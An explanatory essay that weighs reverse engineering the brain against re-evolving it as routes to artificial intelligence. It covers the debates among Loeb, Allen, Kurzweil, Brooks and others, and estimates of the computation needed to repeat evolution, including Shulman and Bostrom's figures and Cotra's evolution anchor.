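# Reverse engineering the brain or re-evolving it: which shortcuts to artificial intelligence are plausible

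## The two routes and the terms they need

Reverse engineering the brain and re-evolving it are two proposed routes to artificial intelligence. Reverse engineering means working back from the brain to a design, either by copying its wiring or by extracting the principles on which it works. Re-evolving means running variation and selection on computers until they produce something intelligent, without designing the result in advance. Both proposals start from the fact that natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce human intelligence. Some writers conclude that engineers must either repeat that search or understand the resulting brain in detail before they can build something comparable, while others think engineers can skip most of that work.

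Each route's name covers several projects, which differ enormously in the resources and understanding they require. Flight is a useful comparison because people watched birds for centuries before they built aeroplanes, and most ways of using a brain as a model for AI have a counterpart in using a bird's wing as a model for an aeroplane's.

### Brains and the search that produced them

A brain is a network of cells called neurons. A neuron receives chemical signals from other neurons through branches called dendrites. Some signals make it more likely to become active, and others make it less likely. When it becomes active, a burst of electricity runs down a long fibre called the axon and releases chemicals onto the next cells. The junction where one neuron acts on another is a synapse. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) gives the human brain 86 billion neurons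 and 100 trillion connections, which is just over a thousand per neuron. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

Such a map leaves out a lot of detail, and anyone who proposes to copy a brain has to decide how much of it to include. For example, a maggot has a neuron, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that signals when the body has stretched too far. It fires faster the further the body stretches, so its firing rate indicates how far the body has stretched, not just whether it has stretched too far. Chemicals called neuromodulators also change how whole regions of the brain respond over seconds to minutes. Quanta Magazine reports that a modern artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

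Natural selection built all of it. Animals of one species differ, partly because they inherit different genomes (the DNA that parents pass on). Some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit their parents' DNA. Any procedure that, like natural selection, produces variants, scores them and keeps the ones that score well is an evolutionary search, and the rule that scores them is its fitness function. Nature's fitness function, which nobody wrote, amounts to the number of descendants. It applies to the whole animal at once, so a slightly better wing does not raise the score of a bird that dies young of an infection.

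Genes build a bird's wing, but the young bird learns to use it better. This learning happens within one lifetime, mostly through changes in the connections between neurons. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out that pathways in the brain strengthen with use and weaken without it. A learning rule is a procedure by which a brain or an artificial network changes its connections in response to experience. Evolution, or a designer's search, is the slow outer loop that shapes a learner, and the learner's own learning is the fast inner loop.

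Quanta Magazine reports that researchers who compare the energy use of brains and artificial networks have not settled whether to count hundreds of millions of years of evolution or only an individual's lifetime as the equivalent of a machine's training. Most arguments about how hard it is to build intelligence have the same ambiguity, and the choice can change the answer by many orders of magnitude.

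### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network borrows from the brain the idea of units with adjustable connections, and little else. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit's output affects the next. A unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt publicised in 1958, read holes punched in a card and predicted whether the next hole would fall on the left or the right. It then adjusted its weights depending on whether it was correct.

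The designer of a network chooses an architecture, a loss function and a learning rule. The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections. The loss function gives a single number for how badly the network is performing, and a reward function is the same thing with the sign reversed. The learning rule for most modern networks is some form of gradient descent.

A wing shows how gradient descent works. Greydanus (2020), in *Story of Flight*, derives one from scratch: he simulates a wind tunnel, calculates how small changes to an object's outline would alter the result, and lets gradient descent deform a rectangle into a wing. For a smaller case, suppose that the only thing to set is the wing's tilt, a, in degrees, and that the loss is (a − 4)². At a tilt of 10 the slope of the loss is 2 × (10 − 4) = 12. Gradient descent steps against the slope by some fraction of it, say a tenth,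 which brings the tilt to 8.8. There the slope is 9.6, and the next step brings it to 7.84. The steps shrink as the tilt closes in on 4. For a network with loss L the rule is the same for every weight w:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size. Backpropagation is the method that works back from the error at the output to the slope for each weight, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote the influential paper on training networks with it in 1986. The adjustable connection came into computing from the study of brains. Backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience.

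An evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate. Gradient descent also needs the slope of that score, which is far more informative when there are billions of weights to set because it gives a direction for every weight at once. But someone has to be able to calculate the slope, and the descent can stop at a point where every small step makes the score worse even though a much better answer lies elsewhere.

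### What "reverse engineering" covers

Copying a pigeon's wing means measuring it down to the last feather and muscle and rebuilding it. The attraction of copying is that the builder doesn't need to know why the wing works. To dip the inside wing in a turn, a bird moves the entire wing, whereas an aeroplane moves only a small flap, the aileron. In the National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight*, Kenneth Dial, who filmed birds in wind tunnels with X-rays, gives this as one reason birds turn so much faster than planes. A good enough copy would have that ability even if its builder had never noticed it. The equivalent for a brain is to copy its wiring, and the full version is whole brain emulation, a simulation of one particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

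Copying the brain's wiring doesn't by itself explain how the brain works. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that ChatGPT's engineers have its every connection and weight, but this hasn't given anyone a quick or deep understanding of how it works. That is a fair warning to neuroscientists who hope to learn the brain's methods from a connectome. It is not an objection to copying the brain to get a working machine, because ChatGPT runs without that understanding.

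Extracting the brain's algorithms differs from copying its wiring. The vision scientist Marr (1982) held that fully understanding any information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The first is the goal, which is to add, because addition is the right operation for combining prices. The second is the algorithm, such as adding digits from right to left and carrying. The third is the hardware. A child doing sums on paper may use the same algorithm as the cash register on different hardware. For a wing, the goal is to hold up a weight and steer it, one method of steering is to make one side lift more than the other, and the hardware may be feathers and bone or cloth and wood. Someone who copies the brain's wiring is copying hardware and hopes to reproduce the other two levels as a result, while someone who extracts an algorithm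 wants to use it without the original hardware.

Marr thought that trying to understand perception from neurons alone was like trying to understand bird flight "by studying only feathers", because feathers make sense only once one understands aerodynamics. The computer scientist Ford (2019) applies this comparison to AI. He says the Wright brothers asked about lift, stability and the dynamics of turning, and the laws they needed apply to any wing, natural or artificial. He holds that the laws of thought likewise apply to any reasoner. The comparison is only as good as the theory of thought that replaces aerodynamics. Extraction can go wrong even when the theory is sound. Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes, both based on the same theory of the task. Experiments on human perception showed that the brain does not use the first, and gave the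 best evidence that it uses something close to the second.

The loosest kind of reverse engineering takes only a hint from nature. Wing-warping is the standard example. The Wrights changed the angle at which the wings on one side met the wind, so that side lifted more and the aircraft turned. TU Delft's *Fly like a bird* says the brothers closely observed how birds reshape their wings to change course, then built a biplane with a motor and propellers that did not copy any bird. Smithsonian Magazine (2020) says they realised the principle and then confirmed it by watching vultures. Orville Wright's remark on the subject fits the second account better. He compared learning flight from a bird to learning magic from a magician, because one sees what to look for only after one knows the trick. If this is generally true, a hint from nature is most useful to people who already have much of the answer.

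Hints from nature also bring in features that a machine doesn't need. The first aeroplanes had high wings and landed with their tails down, as birds do, and an essay from the University of Houston describes later progress as shedding such features one by one. AI has also borrowed individual features from nature. The Transmitter traces convolutional networks, which recognise objects in images, to the visual cortex, and compares dropout (switching off units at random during training) to the failure of synapses. It also stresses that the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and other language models, bears little resemblance to a brain.

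The boundary between a hint and an algorithm is not sharp. Convolutional networks adopted the layered arrangement that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats, from lines up to whole images, while gradient descent supplied the weights, so the arrangement could count as either. A research programme may also combine approaches. Ganguli (2026) looks to neuroscience for clues about the advantages that biological intelligence still has over AI, which is borrowing, and also proposes "digital twins" of the brain, which are closer to copies.

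### What "re-evolving" covers

Taken literally, re-evolving a wing would mean simulating natural history. The program would include air, bodies, food and predators, and it would start with animals that could not fly. Nobody would specify a wing or even make flight a goal. Flight might evolve if it helped the animals survive and reproduce. Re-evolving intelligence in the same way would mean starting with simple nervous systems and waiting to see whether intelligence evolved.

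Far more often, people run an evolutionary search over parts that they have designed. The German engineer Rechenberg (2000) describes an early case from the summer of 1964. He joined six flat strips along their edges and put them in a wind tunnel. Each of the five joints could lock at any of 51 angles, two degrees apart, which allows 51⁵ = 345,025,251 shapes. He started from an irregular zigzag and searched for the shape with the least drag. Everyone already knew that this was a flat plate, so the experiment tested the search method. Adjusting one joint at a time got stuck at an S-shaped fold, and so did estimating the slope and following it. He succeeded by making small random changes and keeping each one only if it lowered the drag. When the candidates are the structure or weights of an artificial neural network, this kind of search is called neuroevolution.

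Rechenberg supplied the strips, the hinges, the wind tunnel and a fitness function that measured exactly what he wanted, whereas natural selection worked without a designer. An estimate of how long natural selection took is therefore directly relevant to a plan to simulate natural history, but only loosely relevant to a search like Rechenberg's, where the amount of searching needed depends on how much the designer has already supplied.

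### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing laid out the choice in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), when electronic computers were only a few years old. He proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, and said he would be surprised if playing it well took more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate would need some fifty years to write that much, provided that "nothing went into the waste-paper basket", so he wanted a quicker method.

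Turing suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. The experimenter would build one child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" to natural selection. The experimenter's trials are the outer loop, and the machine's education is the inner loop. The process is an evolutionary search over designed parts, with a person doing the scoring. Turing had already written of a "genetical or evolutionary search" in 1948, in a passage quoted in Langdon's bibliography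 of genetic programming.

Turing wrote that "one may hope" the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter could save time on both scoring and variation. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to judge sooner. The experimenter is also not restricted to random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

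He still wanted some randomness in the learning itself. He gave the example of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only one is 81, and counting up from 51 reaches it on the thirty-first try, much sooner than random guessing would on average. But he thought that learning probably has a very large number of satisfactory solutions, and that a systematic search might have to start with an enormous block that contains none of them.

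Turing had experimented with a child machine himself and taught it a few things, but he called his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. In his proposal, the experimenter's great advantage over evolution is being able to trace the cause of a weakness, yet he added a few pages later that a teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The two remarks can both stand, because the second is mostly about the later education of a machine whose design is already well tried. But how much time the experimenter saves over evolution then depends on how well people can understand the early machines, which work badly. It depends even more on whether a newborn brain is like a notebook of mostly blank sheets, as Turing presumed without offering evidence. If most of the pages are already written at birth, the experimenter has a far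 longer search ahead.

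## The argument from evolutionary time and the reply to it

Turing hoped that a newborn's brain would contain little mechanism. Gerald Loeb, a professor of biomedical engineering at the University of Southern California, thinks that evolution put an enormous amount of mechanism there, and that nobody can say when machines will match the result. His opponents argue that if natural selection produced intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to do it much faster.

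### Loeb's case

Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”*, was answering people who expect a singularity soon. A singularity, as the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines it, is a rapid rise in intelligence to far above the human level, with each generation of machines creating a more intelligent one. Loeb's argument has four steps:

1. The many types of neuron and the connections between them result from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. So do the genetically controlled processes by which a brain develops and learns.
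2. Biological intelligence depends on these details. It emerges from many different kinds of computation in different parts of the nervous system, and a single neuron handles information in a far more complex way than a transistor does.
3. Neuroscientists keep finding more of these details, and the known complexity of the brain grows faster than electronics improves.
4. So nobody can say what people will learn about human intelligence, what technology they would need to replicate it, or how long that would take.

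Loeb compares the situation to space travel. While engineers went from propeller planes to jets to rockets, and novelists imagined people colonising the universe, astronomers found that the Sun belongs to one galaxy among billions. Spacecraft have now left the solar system, but the known universe has grown by far more than the distance they have covered. Similarly, he says, chip makers can fit nearly as many transistors on a piece of silicon as the brain has neurons, but neuroscientists have learned how much more complex each neuron is than a transistor.

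The comparison works only if the destination is the edge of the universe. Human intelligence is a fixed destination like the Moon, which astronomers' discoveries did not move further away. Neurons work the same way whether or not anyone understands them, so a new discovery changes only the estimate of the distance. Estimates that have risen for decades may well rise again, which gives Loeb a reason for caution. But he also says that the singularity can be near only if fundamental discoveries about the nervous system are about to stop. That follows only if a machine needs the details that neuroscientists have yet to discover, and he doesn't argue that it does.

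Loeb's concessions make the gap more important. He grants that the work may eventually lead to something resembling human intelligence. He also expects dense networks of simple, 1950s-style artificial neurons to make whole professions obsolete, as the aeroplane did the ocean liner, even if nobody improves the neurons. An accountant's job takes a fair amount of intelligence, so if a network of simple units can do all of it, that much intelligence does not depend on the details of biological neurons. Loeb would then have to name the abilities that do.

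### Allen and Greaves on the pace of discovery

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, had already made a similar case with his colleague Mark Greaves in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2005 that exponential progress in technology would bring the singularity around 2045. Allen and Greaves held that to meet this date, scientists would have to make far faster progress in understanding every facet of the brain. The technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2015) calls their article the most thoughtful counter-argument he has seen.

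They expected a slowdown instead, because of what they called the complexity brake. The further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, that researchers find more variation among neurons the closer they look. Allen attributed this complexity to evolution. *Week 6*, a post on a Harvard course blog, quotes his claim that millions of years of evolution have precisely shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job.

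Whether such a brake can cancel exponential progress depends on how fast the difficulty grows and how fast research tools improve. The NESS (2010), the site of a sceptics' society, gives the example of a problem in which each 1 per cent of improvement is ten times as hard as the one before. If research tools also become ten times as powerful every seven years, the two kinds of growth cancel out, and researchers gain 1 per cent every seven years and need 700 years for the whole problem. If the difficulty only doubled at each step, they would gain 1 per cent about every two years. The tenfold figure was only illustrative, and nobody knows the real one for the brain. But the example shows why the sequencing of the human genome may be a poor guide to neuroscience, since the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to decode as the first.

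The brake slows the understanding of brains, so it slows AI only if AI depends on that understanding. Allen and Greaves argued that it does. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument in steps and lists three possible sources for the necessary software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, and creating an equivalent from scratch. They argued against duplication by saying that a diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how the bird flies, a comparison that appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. More generally, they held that nobody can create the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

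ChatGPT is a problem for that last claim, because its engineers built it without such an understanding. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) makes a parallel point about duplication, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. The bird diagram rebuts this argument only if the scan leaves out something that flight requires, such as how the muscles respond to a gust. Someone who doesn't understand the bird may not notice the omission until the copy fails.

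### Brooks on which part is hard

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) argued that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence because they took most of evolutionary time to develop. By his dates, single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates around 550 million years ago. Mammals arrived 250 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks concluded that language, reason and expert knowledge are all rather simple once an animal can move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce.

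Brooks considered that the same dates might instead show that progress sped up because evolution had arrived at symbols. AI researchers could then skip the early stages and work with symbols directly, as most of them were doing at the time. He rejected this because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots whose sensors and motors he had connected more directly. That was reasonable evidence about the robots of the 1980s. Language models have since learned to use language from text, without bodies, so at least that ability did not require first building a machine that could move around a room.

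The dates also exaggerate how long sensing and movement took. Nearly three billion of the 3.5 billion years passed before vertebrates appeared, and much of what evolution produced in that time was the chemistry of cells, including photosynthesis. Even if we count only from the first vertebrates, the time before humans appeared is about 220 times as long as the time since. So Brooks is right about the order and the late acceleration, but there is more than one possible explanation for them. Reasoning may be easy to add to an animal that can already sense and move, or it may be a rare accident that happened to take little time.

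Two of Brooks's robots suggest that evolutionary time is a poor measure of how hard an ability is to engineer. Tom and Jerry were identical toy cars with three infrared sensors at the front and one at the rear, each of which reported a single bit. They avoided obstacles, wandered and chased moving objects, and their whole program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates. A fly does far more with its senses, but a few people had designed by hand a crude version of abilities that took evolution around three billion years to produce.

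### The reply from flight

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec answered the pessimists in 1976 with a comparison to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it, and animals likewise show that intelligence is possible. Moravec thought these examples should make engineers very confident of matching them "in short order". Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, attribute to him and to Chalmers the further claim that engineers are already vastly better than evolution at some things and will probably overtake it at the rest before too long.

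The history of flight supports Moravec on possibility but not on timing, since people watched birds for a long time before they built an aeroplane. Copying an animal's wings also wasn't enough. Robitzski (2017), in *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves*, describes the French engineer Clément Ader's steam-powered aircraft, which had large wings modelled on a bat's. By this account, Ader flew several hundred metres but could hardly control the machine. He knew from bats that flight was possible and had copied their wings, but he still lacked a way to control the aircraft, which the Wrights later found.

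Chalmers put the argument in a more general form in 2010:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, then people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone in this dispute would deny the first one. Loeb's own argument starts from it. The disagreement is entirely about the second premise, which needs independent support.

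### Kurzweil's answer to Allen

Kurzweil tried to supply some of that support. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book and had ignored its arguments. He had long maintained, for instance in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), that the brain's design is far simpler than the brain itself.

In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil estimates that describing the brain's connections would take a million times as much information as the genome contains, so the genome can't specify each connection. He says it instead specifies processes that start with a good deal of randomness and then organise themselves as a person encounters the world. He thinks the program for those processes is not extremely complex. If so, Allen was wrong to suppose that evolution had precisely shaped every structure, because the genome has no room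 for that many separate designs. Engineers would then have to recover only the program. Kurzweil did not expect them to write out human intelligence link by link, or to get it by simply running one huge genetic algorithm (an evolutionary search that mutates and recombines candidate solutions).

The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that a short genome can still take a very long time to understand. In Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he gives the example of the protein RHEB, whose role in a cell nobody could deduce from its structure. Researchers had to alter one protein at a time and measure the effect on others. Myers thinks nobody will simulate a whole brain without knowing exactly how RHEB works, and then how all the other proteins work. In Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), he expects "a long hard slog" in physiology, molecular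 biology, genetics and development.

Myers is right that Kurzweil has confused the amount of inherited design with the work of finding it, or at least moved too quickly from one to the other. The size of the genome limits only the amount of design. A cake recipe can fit on a card because the cook already knows how to whisk and the oven supplies the heat, and the genome is similarly brief because the cell supplies the chemistry. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger goes further and argues that one has to run the whole process of growth to find out what the genome will produce.

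But RHEB is an awkward example for Myers because, by his own description, its overall effect is to control how cells multiply. This matters a great deal for simulating the growth of a brain from an embryo. An artificial network has no cells that multiply, and its designer can add a million units by changing a number.

### Sejnowski and Horgan on the engineering challenge

The US National Academy of Engineering made reverse-engineering the brain one of its "grand challenges". Terry Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, wrote that this goal was "becoming increasingly plausible" because scientists were learning more about the brain and computers were becoming more powerful. The science writer John Horgan disagreed in the Scientific American article *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*

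Horgan took his evidence from the two simulations that Sejnowski had presented as the state of the art. One, by Dharmendra Modha at IBM, had about as many neurons as a cat's brain, in roughly the same arrangement. The other, Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, modeled neurons and synapses in much more detail. Neither had input from senses or output to muscles, and the activity in both resembled that of a brain asleep or in an epileptic seizure. Markram accused Modha of "mass deception" and said the IBM program was nowhere near as complex as an ant's brain. Yet Markram had said that people could build a human brain in ten years, and no one did. Horgan thought both programs were about as much like a brain as the plastic models that neuroscientists keep on their desks.

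He explained the failure by saying that neuroscientists don't know what to include in a simulation. By one common calculation, the brain performs at least 10¹⁵ operations per second, but this assumes that only signals crossing synapses matter. The brain may also process information at levels below and above the neuron, and it may use many different codes that change with experience. If so, a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would not necessarily match the brain.

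This is a serious objection to copying the brain, because without a theory the only safe choice is to keep every detail, which nobody can do. It applies much less to a designer who borrows one idea from the brain and tests whether a machine works better with it. Horgan also overstated his opponent's position, since "increasingly plausible" is much weaker than "imminent".

### Does "took long" mean "needs long"?

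Other methods of producing intelligence need not take as long as natural selection did. Someone who finds a lost ring in a field after ten years of digging holes at random has not learned how long the search would have taken with a metal detector. There are several reasons to think that a search with a purpose could be much shorter.

Evolution was not a directed search for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a cleverer animal often needs more energy and matures more slowly, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour. In a very dangerous environment, the animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Selection then favours intelligence weakly or not at all, which delays improvements that depend on earlier ones. Many of the hundreds of millions of years of evolution may therefore have contributed very little to intelligence.

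Most selection also acted on traits other than intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for example, kept evolving in response to each other. Much of evolution may have gone into the molecules that provide cells with energy, whereas a computer can run on mains electricity. The brain itself also has features that a machine can do without. Robitzski mentions the mechanisms that assemble it in the womb and repair it throughout life.

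Finally, evolution cannot plan. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it doesn't exploit the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. It can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, but Turing's experimenter could step in. An engineer could also give candidates a series of intelligence tests, each slightly harder than the last, whereas animals had to cope with whatever happened to them.

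Some of the evolutionary work that looks irrelevant may have been necessary, though. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum, who argued in 2004 that the organisation of the genome, which is older than any nervous system, helped the search that followed. It determines which variations a mutation can produce, so a designer who starts without it needs another way to make useful variations likely. Animals also evolved in a physically realistic world, which a programmer would have to simulate or replace. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably work better than an imitation of nature, but they present this as plausible and have no experimental evidence for it.

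Loeb can accept most of this. He mentions the hundreds of millions of years mainly to explain why the brain is so intricate, and a wasteful search can still produce something intricate. But waste makes it more likely that many of the details have nothing to do with intelligence. Loeb needs to show that a large share of them matter to intelligence, and the length of the search doesn't help him show that.

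### Does "blind search did it" mean "engineers soon will"?

The optimists' inference also has gaps. Shulman and Bostrom divide Chalmers's second premise into three claims. The first is that producing human intelligence was not hard for evolution, because evolution did produce it. The second is that what was not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. The third, which Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant, is that if something is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

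Evolution may have been unlikely to produce intelligence, even though it did. People would find that intelligence had evolved in their past however unlikely that was, so its evolution on Earth doesn't show that it was likely.

The claim about engineers depends on how good AI researchers are at finding new methods, which has to be shown separately because evolution is no evidence about it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a person who is confident enough in those researchers no longer needs the evolutionary argument, since such researchers could also solve problems that are extremely difficult for blind search. The argument therefore helps only people who think that engineers can probably do what evolution did but perhaps not much else.

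Instead of relying on their own ingenuity, engineers could run the evolutionary search itself on fast enough computers. They wouldn't need to understand intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom calculated that a straightforward repetition of the search would take more computing power than even another century of steady hardware improvement would provide.

Knowing that evolution produced brains settles very little, since people who know it still make very different forecasts. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Kurzweil expected computers to match people by 2029 in the areas where people were still ahead. Brooks expected machines as intelligent and conscious as humans to take well over a hundred years. He allowed 50 to 100 years for the equivalent of a dog, but with a much worse nose. The economist Robin Hanson gave a century or so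 if people manage to emulate brains, and two to four centuries if they don't. His date depends on which shortcut works, which shows that the three were really disagreeing about the shortcuts.

The same year, Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, sided with neither camp. He said that retracing evolution would be very difficult as engineering, and he recommended taking inspiration from biology without copying it, though he did not yet have a finished method for doing so. Babies learn a great deal about the physical world in their first months without anyone labelling it for them, and when LeCun discussed how to make machines learn that way, he said, "We have no idea."

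### The questions that remain

To choose between the two arguments, one has to answer more specific questions:

1. How much computation would it take to repeat the evolutionary search, and how much of the search could a designer leave out?
2. Was intelligence a likely result of that search, or did evolution on Earth get lucky?
3. How much of the brain's wiring does the genome specify? Kurzweil needs the answer to be "little", and it also has to be possible to recover the program without repeating all of the growth.
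4. Can anyone copy the wiring of a whole brain and get a working mind, given Horgan's doubt about which details to include?
5. Can neuroscientists find principles that are useful to engineers long before they understand the whole brain?
6. Which parts of the brain does a designer have to copy: its learning rule, its rewards or its wiring?
7. How much can an evolutionary search achieve when people have already designed the parts?
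8. Can a machine learn enough from what humans have written to make both routes unnecessary?

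## How much computation it would take to repeat evolution

Re-evolving intelligence without understanding it requires a computer fast enough to run the search. The usual way to estimate the required speed is to add up the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that lived over the course of evolution. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

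### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on the number of neurons in evolving animals. This let them leave out bacteria and similar cells, about 5 × 10³⁰ of which are alive today, and the time before nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. Counting animals instead of neurons would mislead, because scoring the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary search. To score a brain, a program probably has to grow it, let it learn and test how it behaves, which takes more computation for a bee than for a gnat.

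Shulman and Bostrom started with insects, which make up most of the weight of animal life on land. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵. The neuron count is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. This gives 10²⁴ neurons, and multiplying by ten to include all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than ten million people, who together had less than a millionth as many neurons as the insects.

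The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes, a question Horgan said neuroscientists could not answer. Very simple models need about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments multiplies that by 1,000 to 10,000. A coarse model that treats groups of neurons as units can need as little as 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

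Finally, Shulman and Bostrom wanted to fit a billion years of evolution into one year of computing, so the simulation has to run 10⁹ times faster than life. With the simple neuron model, this requires

10²⁵ neurons × 10³ FLOP/s per neuron × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s.

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the whole run would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

The published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top of the range follows from the most detailed neuron model, but the bottom doesn't follow from the model that needs the least computation. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron, the same multiplication gives 10³⁴ FLOP/s, so reaching 10³¹ would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second.

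Correcting the figure strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress in computing would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, managed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century of progress at that rate would add fifteen orders of magnitude and bring the K computer's successor to 10³¹ FLOP/s. That machine would reach the bottom of the published range but would be a thousand times too slow to meet the corrected requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP/s.

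### Cotra's evolution anchor

A similar calculation by Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave a lower total. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when people could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation this might take with six biological quantities, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor is all the computation in animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans:

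10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The time is roughly the age of the first nervous systems. The other two inputs, the number of animals and the computation each performs, are based on nematodes, small worms of which perhaps 10²⁰ to 10²² are alive at once. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumed that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. Together the worms perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform nearly as much, but for almost all of the period there were far fewer people or none. Cotra therefore treated the average ancestor as something like a nematode.

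Cotra's total is about 3,000 times smaller than Shulman and Bostrom's middle case, mostly because she left out insects and other animals with more neurons than a nematode. Her figure for the human brain implies about 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁴ insect neurons would perform 10²⁸ FLOP/s, a thousand times as much as all the nematodes. Even if the average insect had only 3,000 neurons, insects would perform 30 times as much computation as nematodes. Insects belong in the total even though they aren't human ancestors, because Cotra set out to count all animals, and modern nematodes aren't human ancestors either.

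Cotra thought it about 90 per cent likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She gave only a 10 per cent chance that the evolution anchor was the best guide to the amount needed, and assigned most of the remaining probability to anchors that implied less computation. People therefore treat 10⁴¹ FLOP as close to an upper bound.

Her best evidence was that machines had already learned to do some things that animals evolved to do, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with vastly less computation. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. By her figures, the animals of the past together performed that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons,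 which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish. A jellyfish and a StarCraft player are hard to compare, but the gap in ability is so large that the comparison doesn't need to be exact.

Cotra also argued that 10⁴¹ FLOP was almost twenty orders of magnitude more computation than anyone could afford, and that even an expert could not be confident that a run of that size would fail. That is a good reason not to rule out success, but a much weaker reason to be 90 per cent sure of it. She said someone could defend a 25 per cent chance that even more computation would be necessary, instead of her own 10 per cent, but she did not see how anyone could defend 50 per cent.

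She could think of several ways to improve on evolution, but she didn't lower the total to reflect them, partly because she might also have left out computation that would raise it. For instance, simulating the DNA of an animal with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating its nervous system. She called this decision an "easy fudge" and said that she had spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any other.

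### The distance from current training runs

The largest publicly known training run is that of Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimates that it used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) points out that companies often keep the amount of computation secret, so larger runs may exist.

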